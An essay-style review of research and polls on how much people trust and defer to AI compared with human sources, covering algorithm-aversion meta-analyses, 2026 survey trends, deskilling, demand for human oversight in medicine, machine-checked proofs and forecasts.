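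Shared errors are a reason to discount later answers and to check with a source that reached its view in another way. The first answer still deserves the same deference, because its accuracy doesn't depend on whether anyone else asked. For the patient who asked about ibuprofen, the leaflet in the box is a better check than a friend with the same chatbot. So is her doctor, unless the doctor asked that chatbot the same question.

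## Whether the difference will last: trends up to December 2026 and the forces behind them

How much deference an AI deserves depends largely on its accuracy, and AI systems have become far more accurate since researchers ran most of the experiments on algorithm aversion. If people respond to accuracy, the difference in how they treat AI and human sources should be changing. In experiments, people have come to judge AI about as competent as a human. In surveys, more people report using AI each year, but more also report worrying about it.

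### Shrinking aversion in experiments

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans (d = −0.21), but the gap narrowed over time:

| Published | All responses | Judgements of competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
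| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | – |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of −0.42 means that a randomly chosen response to AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 38 per cent of the time. At −0.12 the figure is 47 per cent. People came to judge AI and humans as equally competent, but their feelings and behaviour still slightly favoured humans.

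The table compares different experiments, so the change may partly reflect what researchers chose to study. Aversion averaged −0.27 when the human was an expert and almost zero (0.01) when the human was not, so a shift towards comparisons with ordinary people would shrink the average even if attitudes stayed the same. This difference also supports the idea that expertise explains why Önkal and Logg found opposite results. The newest articles date from 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so the gap had probably narrowed before most participants had used a chatbot like it.

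Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that effects are smaller in more realistic studies, but the individual comparisons support this only weakly. Aversion was a little lower when participants had money at stake (−0.16, compared with −0.22) and when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14, compared with −0.23). Both differences could be due to chance, and the 21 effects from field studies averaged −0.25.

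*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) found a similar average of −0.15 across 287 effects from 119,358 people, and also describes the reluctance as small and decreasing. The two analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Only 37 of the 287 effects involved general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only seven came from real-world settings.

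The more detailed patterns are less certain than the overall trend. For example, Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was strongest toward robots (−0.83, from 13 effects), whereas Qin, Lu and colleagues had found that robots fared better than algorithms.

AI-written text has also become more convincing. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, pooled 60 effects from experiments on AI-generated misinformation. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, the more recent studies found that people gave AI text more credibility and AI images less. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), writing for the panel in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, say that people now often find false AI text more believable than true information. This trend probably has more to do with the writing than with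 the source, since newer models write better and people who believe an unlabelled falsehood have not decided to trust an AI.

### Rising use and falling acceptance

Surveys of the general public point the other way. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and another 1,488 in mid-2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in a decision rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Acceptance clearly fell for at least four of the seven kinds of decision surveyed. Swiss news coverage of AI grew sharply between the two surveys, but without a comparison group the study cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change. The questions were about using AI in decisions, and people might object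 to that but still believe what a chatbot tells them about history.

American polls show that both use of AI and worry about it are rising. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover AI in general. On health, WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* reports a poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, and CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice* reports one by Ohio State University's medical centre.

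| Share of American adults who | Earlier | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 33% (2024) | 49% | Pew Research Center |
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% (2025) | 51% | Quinnipiac University |
| Use AI for health information at least monthly | 17% (2024) | 29% | KFF, in WHIO |
| Are more concerned than excited about AI | 37% (2021) | 52% | Pew Research Center |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (2025) | 55% | Quinnipiac University |
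| Are open to AI in their own medical care | 52% (2024) | 42% | Ohio State, in CIDRAP |

Pew changed the wording of its question about chatbots between 2024 and 2026, which may account for part of the first increase. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time hardly changed, and was 21 per cent in March 2026.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed the same 114 American adults from June 2024 to August 2025, whereas polls interview different people each time. Their average self-rated dependence on AI rose slightly, from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20. Their attitudes to AI weakened in both directions, with positive attitudes falling from 3.84 to 3.65 on a five-point scale and negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17.

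The rise was modest, and only 41 per cent of participants reported more dependence than at the start. All of them had taken part in a five-week experiment on AI use in 2024, and those who later dropped out were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed. "Dependence" includes trouble controlling one's use and discomfort without AI, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that someone believes more of AI's claims.

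### Why use, competence ratings and liking move apart

These trends are compatible because people use, rate and like AI for different reasons. Suppose a patient thinks a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time and her doctor 95 per cent. She may still ask the chatbot about a mild rash, because it answers in a minute and she would have to wait two weeks for an appointment. If chatbots become easier to reach, she will use them more without trusting them more.

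Many Americans are in a similar position. If 51 per cent have researched something with AI and only 21 per cent trust its information most of the time, at least 30 per cent have used it for research without trusting it that often.

People judge AI's competence by what they have seen or heard it do, but whether they like it also depends on things unrelated to the truth of its claims, such as its effect on jobs. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent in a year. A translator who has lost clients to AI may think it competent and dislike it for that reason. Polls about whether people like AI are therefore a poor guide to whether they will believe a particular claim it makes.

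### Accuracy, feedback and familiarity

As AI becomes more accurate, people should rely on it more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems they had seen perform better or researchers had described as more accurate. In the research that Zehnle and colleagues pooled, aversion averaged −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when they performed equally well and −0.11 when the AI performed better. The last figure is not reliably different from zero, but people who cared only about performance would have clearly preferred the better AI.

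Accuracy also determines how often people see a mistake. Someone who asks ten questions of a system that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong answer. At 99.5 per cent accuracy, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. She then has less reason to check, but she also gets little practice at noticing errors and may be unprepared for a serious one.

People can adjust to a system's accuracy only if they find out which answers were right, as the experiments with and without feedback showed. A programmer often learns within seconds that a chatbot's code doesn't run, but a patient may never learn whether a painkiller harmed her kidneys. Even if AI improves equally in programming and medicine, people's habits should therefore change faster in programming.

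Familiarity with AI goes with both more trust and more concern. In a Quinnipiac poll, 25 per cent of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI trusted its information at least most of the time, and 50 per cent were very concerned about AI. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 12 and 31 per cent. People who know more about AI may see both its usefulness and its dangers more clearly, though people who already had strong views may also have chosen to learn more.

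Differences by age also suggest that familiarity alone does not remove resistance to AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 26 per cent of the youngest generation trusted AI's information at least most of the time, compared with 15 per cent of baby boomers. Yet young adults have become more pessimistic than older people about AI in healthcare. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to make patients' health worse rose from 29 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent, while the share among people aged 65 and over fell from 33 to 26 per cent.

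Long experience may instead make people more selective. Suh and colleagues describe a study in which Charlotte Kobiella and others followed up with a group of office workers after a year. The workers had moved from experimenting with language models to using them for particular purposes, guided by efficiency, control and how fulfilling they found the work.

### Texts that nobody can attribute

Readers can treat AI and human sources differently only if they know, or think they know, which one they are reading. Telling them apart is becoming harder as companies build AI text into search engines and messaging, which Valenzuela and Herasimenka see as a reason to worry more about text than about fake videos. People may also overestimate their ability to tell the difference. In Quinnipiac's poll, 56 per cent were confident that they could recognise an AI-generated video, while 28 per cent said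 they had shared a video and only later learned that it was AI-generated.

A reader who cannot identify the source of a text has to give it the average credibility of texts like it. Suppose she would be 90 per cent sure of a person's claim and 80 per cent sure of an AI's. If half of such texts come from AI, she should be 85 per cent sure of each claim. If nine in ten do, she should be 81 per cent sure. She then trusts both sources equally, but the human claim has lost nine percentage points of credibility because AI text is less reliable, while the AI claim has gained only one. If AI became the more accurate source, readers would instead believe human writers more than they would if they could identify them.

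Accurate human writers would have an incentive to prove who they are, through a signed byline, a live conversation or an existing relationship with the reader. AI companies could similarly publish the track records of named systems. Readers might then care more about whether a source has an identity and a track record they can look up than about whether it is human.

### Liability and the wish for a human

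The law can preserve a difference even after the accuracy gap has closed. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it imposes no such duty for decisions people make without AI. Li and colleagues also argue that professionals have to justify decisions that affect others, whereas consumers mostly choose for themselves. A doctor who can be sued for a wrong diagnosis therefore has more reason to check an AI's work than a curious user at home does.

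Patients want this oversight too. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports a West Health and Gallup survey of 5,330 Americans. Of these, 56 per cent were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could overrule it, but only 9 per cent wanted it to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. Pew Research Center had earlier found that 60 per cent were uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis or treatment. Much of the difference is probably due to wording, since Gallup asked about AI that a doctor could overrule.

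Whether a doctor is involved seems to matter more to people than whether the doctor or the AI takes the lead. For medical images, 53 per cent in the Gallup survey accepted an AI whose decisions a doctor could override, and 52 per cent accepted a doctor with some help from AI. Only 13 per cent were comfortable with AI alone. The pooled experiments also found stronger aversion to highly autonomous AI (−0.28 on average) than to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05).

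Better accuracy may not change this. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81 per cent wanted both, 14 per cent wanted only the human and 3 per cent wanted only the AI.

Wanting both a doctor and an AI can be a sound way to get accurate results, because the less accurate of the two may still catch mistakes the other misses. But people also want a doctor for reasons other than accuracy. In Pew's survey, 47 per cent expected AI to make the relationship between patients and doctors worse, and only 10 per cent expected AI to make it better. Opinion was much more evenly divided on the accuracy of diagnoses, which 24 per cent expected to get worse and 29 per cent expected to get better. A patient may trust an AI's diagnosis and still want a doctor to sit with her and explain it. That preference could last indefinitely,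 even if she and her doctor both defer to the AI.

### Losing the skill needed to check

Human oversight is useful only if the overseer can recognise mistakes. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described in operators could also affect people's judgement. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that the usual measures of trust and reliance, which researchers take soon after people use an AI, would not reveal such a loss. For example, a doctor who now accepts only correct advice may be losing the ability to recognise mistakes.

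Suh and colleagues cite a year-long study by Upol Ehsan and others in which immediate improvements in cancer specialists' performance hid a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. This need not happen to everyone. *Open Questions* describes research by Riedl and Bogert in which chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they engaged with an AI's feedback.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52 to 96 per cent. Participants remained confident that their AI-assisted solutions to mathematical problems were correct, but on the harder problems they became less confident that they could prove it. Their accuracy ranged from 95 per cent on the easiest problem to 48 per cent on the hardest. The study had no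 more than 36 people in any round and no control group, so it cannot show that using AI reduced anyone's ability to check answers.

If users become less skilled at catching an AI's mistakes, they can lose most of the benefit of a better system. Suppose an AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers and its user catches 80 per cent of them, so 10 get through. A later version makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers, but by then the user catches only 20 per cent, so 8 get through.

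The user would then be in the same position with the AI as most patients already are with their doctors. Patients rarely check a diagnosis, because they don't know how. If people become unable to check either human or AI claims, the difference in how strictly they check them could disappear.

### What machine-checked proofs change

Mathematics gives an early example of the opposite future, in which claims are easy to check. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture had been open since the late 1970s. Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

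An author using Lean writes every step of a proof in a formal language. The program applies fixed rules to check whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The test is the same for a professor, a student and a language model. To know whether the proof is valid, a reader can rely on the checker, a program that has a small core and that many people have tested, instead of deferring to the author.

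She still has to know that the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean, since a valid proof of a badly translated statement proves something else. Mathematicians also want to understand a proof and to know whose ideas it uses. In October, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof about pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. It proves that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. Although a computer had checked the proof, a committee of five outside experts also examined it and accepted it in November. In the committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*,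 Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also said that the earlier human work behind the result had not received proper credit, a problem that no proof checker could have detected.

The source of a claim matters less when the claim is cheap to check. Suppose that believing a wrong claim would cost someone $1,000, that a human source is wrong 2 per cent of the time and an AI 5 per cent, and that a check would catch every mistake. Without checking, she would lose an average of $20 per human claim and $50 per AI claim. If a check costs $5, she should check both claims. If it costs $30, she should check only the AI's, and if it costs $100, she should check neither. The source should affect whether she checks only when a check costs between $20 and $50. When checking is too expensive, the source still matters for how much she believes the claim, because she has little other evidence.

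Most fields have nothing like Lean because their claims can't be stated exactly in formal terms and settled by fixed rules. Judging whether a patient can safely take ibuprofen requires evidence from clinical trials and knowledge of her kidneys and other medicines, and even the best answer is only a probability. Checking a historical claim may require a visit to an archive, and checking a forecast means waiting. Some parts of an answer are easy to test, such as its arithmetic or whether a cited article exists, but an answer can pass those tests and still be wrong. Another AI could check the rest, but the user would then have to trust that AI, which may share the first one's errors.

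### Forecasts for the four differences

The preference for a human source will probably last longest in medicine and other personal matters. Even if AI becomes clearly more accurate than doctors, most people are likely to want a doctor involved for at least the next five years, because accuracy is only part of what they want from a doctor. The preference could weaken faster if doctors become much harder to see, or if services that use AI alone build up long, public safety records. This forecast will have been too cautious if the share who would rely on AI alone in Quinnipiac's question about medical scans rises from 3 per cent to 20 per cent by 2031. The preference is likely to move towards AI much sooner for tasks such as searching records or forecasting demand, where few people value human contact.

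People rate factual claims lower when they are labelled as AI-written, but this penalty should shrink towards zero if AI remains accurate and people hear about it. In the pooled experiments, the penalty in judgements of competence has already shrunk to around zero. A widely reported failure could reverse the trend for a time, especially if people blame AI in general for one system's mistake. The penalty should last for apologies, condolences and other messages that readers value as signs of effort, because better AI writing doesn't show that the sender made an effort.

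In many experiments, people already follow identical advice to a similar degree whether it comes from AI or a human, and that is likely to continue when they know nothing about either source's record. Outside experiments, the advice differs, and AI will probably influence people more than friends or strangers do on factual questions because it can give more reasons at once. Whether people come to follow AI more than they follow experts depends on feedback. They should learn which source is better if they see results quickly, but they may follow good and bad systems equally if results arrive late or never.

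Checking is the hardest of the four to predict, because few experiments have compared how strictly people check the same claim from an AI and from a person. If checking comes to take almost no effort, as it already does for formal proofs, people should check both sources and the difference should disappear. If it stays difficult while AI errors become rarer and people's skills fade, people will probably check AI less and less, until they treat it much as they now treat a trusted doctor. Laws that require human oversight would keep reviewers in place, but those reviewers may stop looking for mistakes if they almost never find any.
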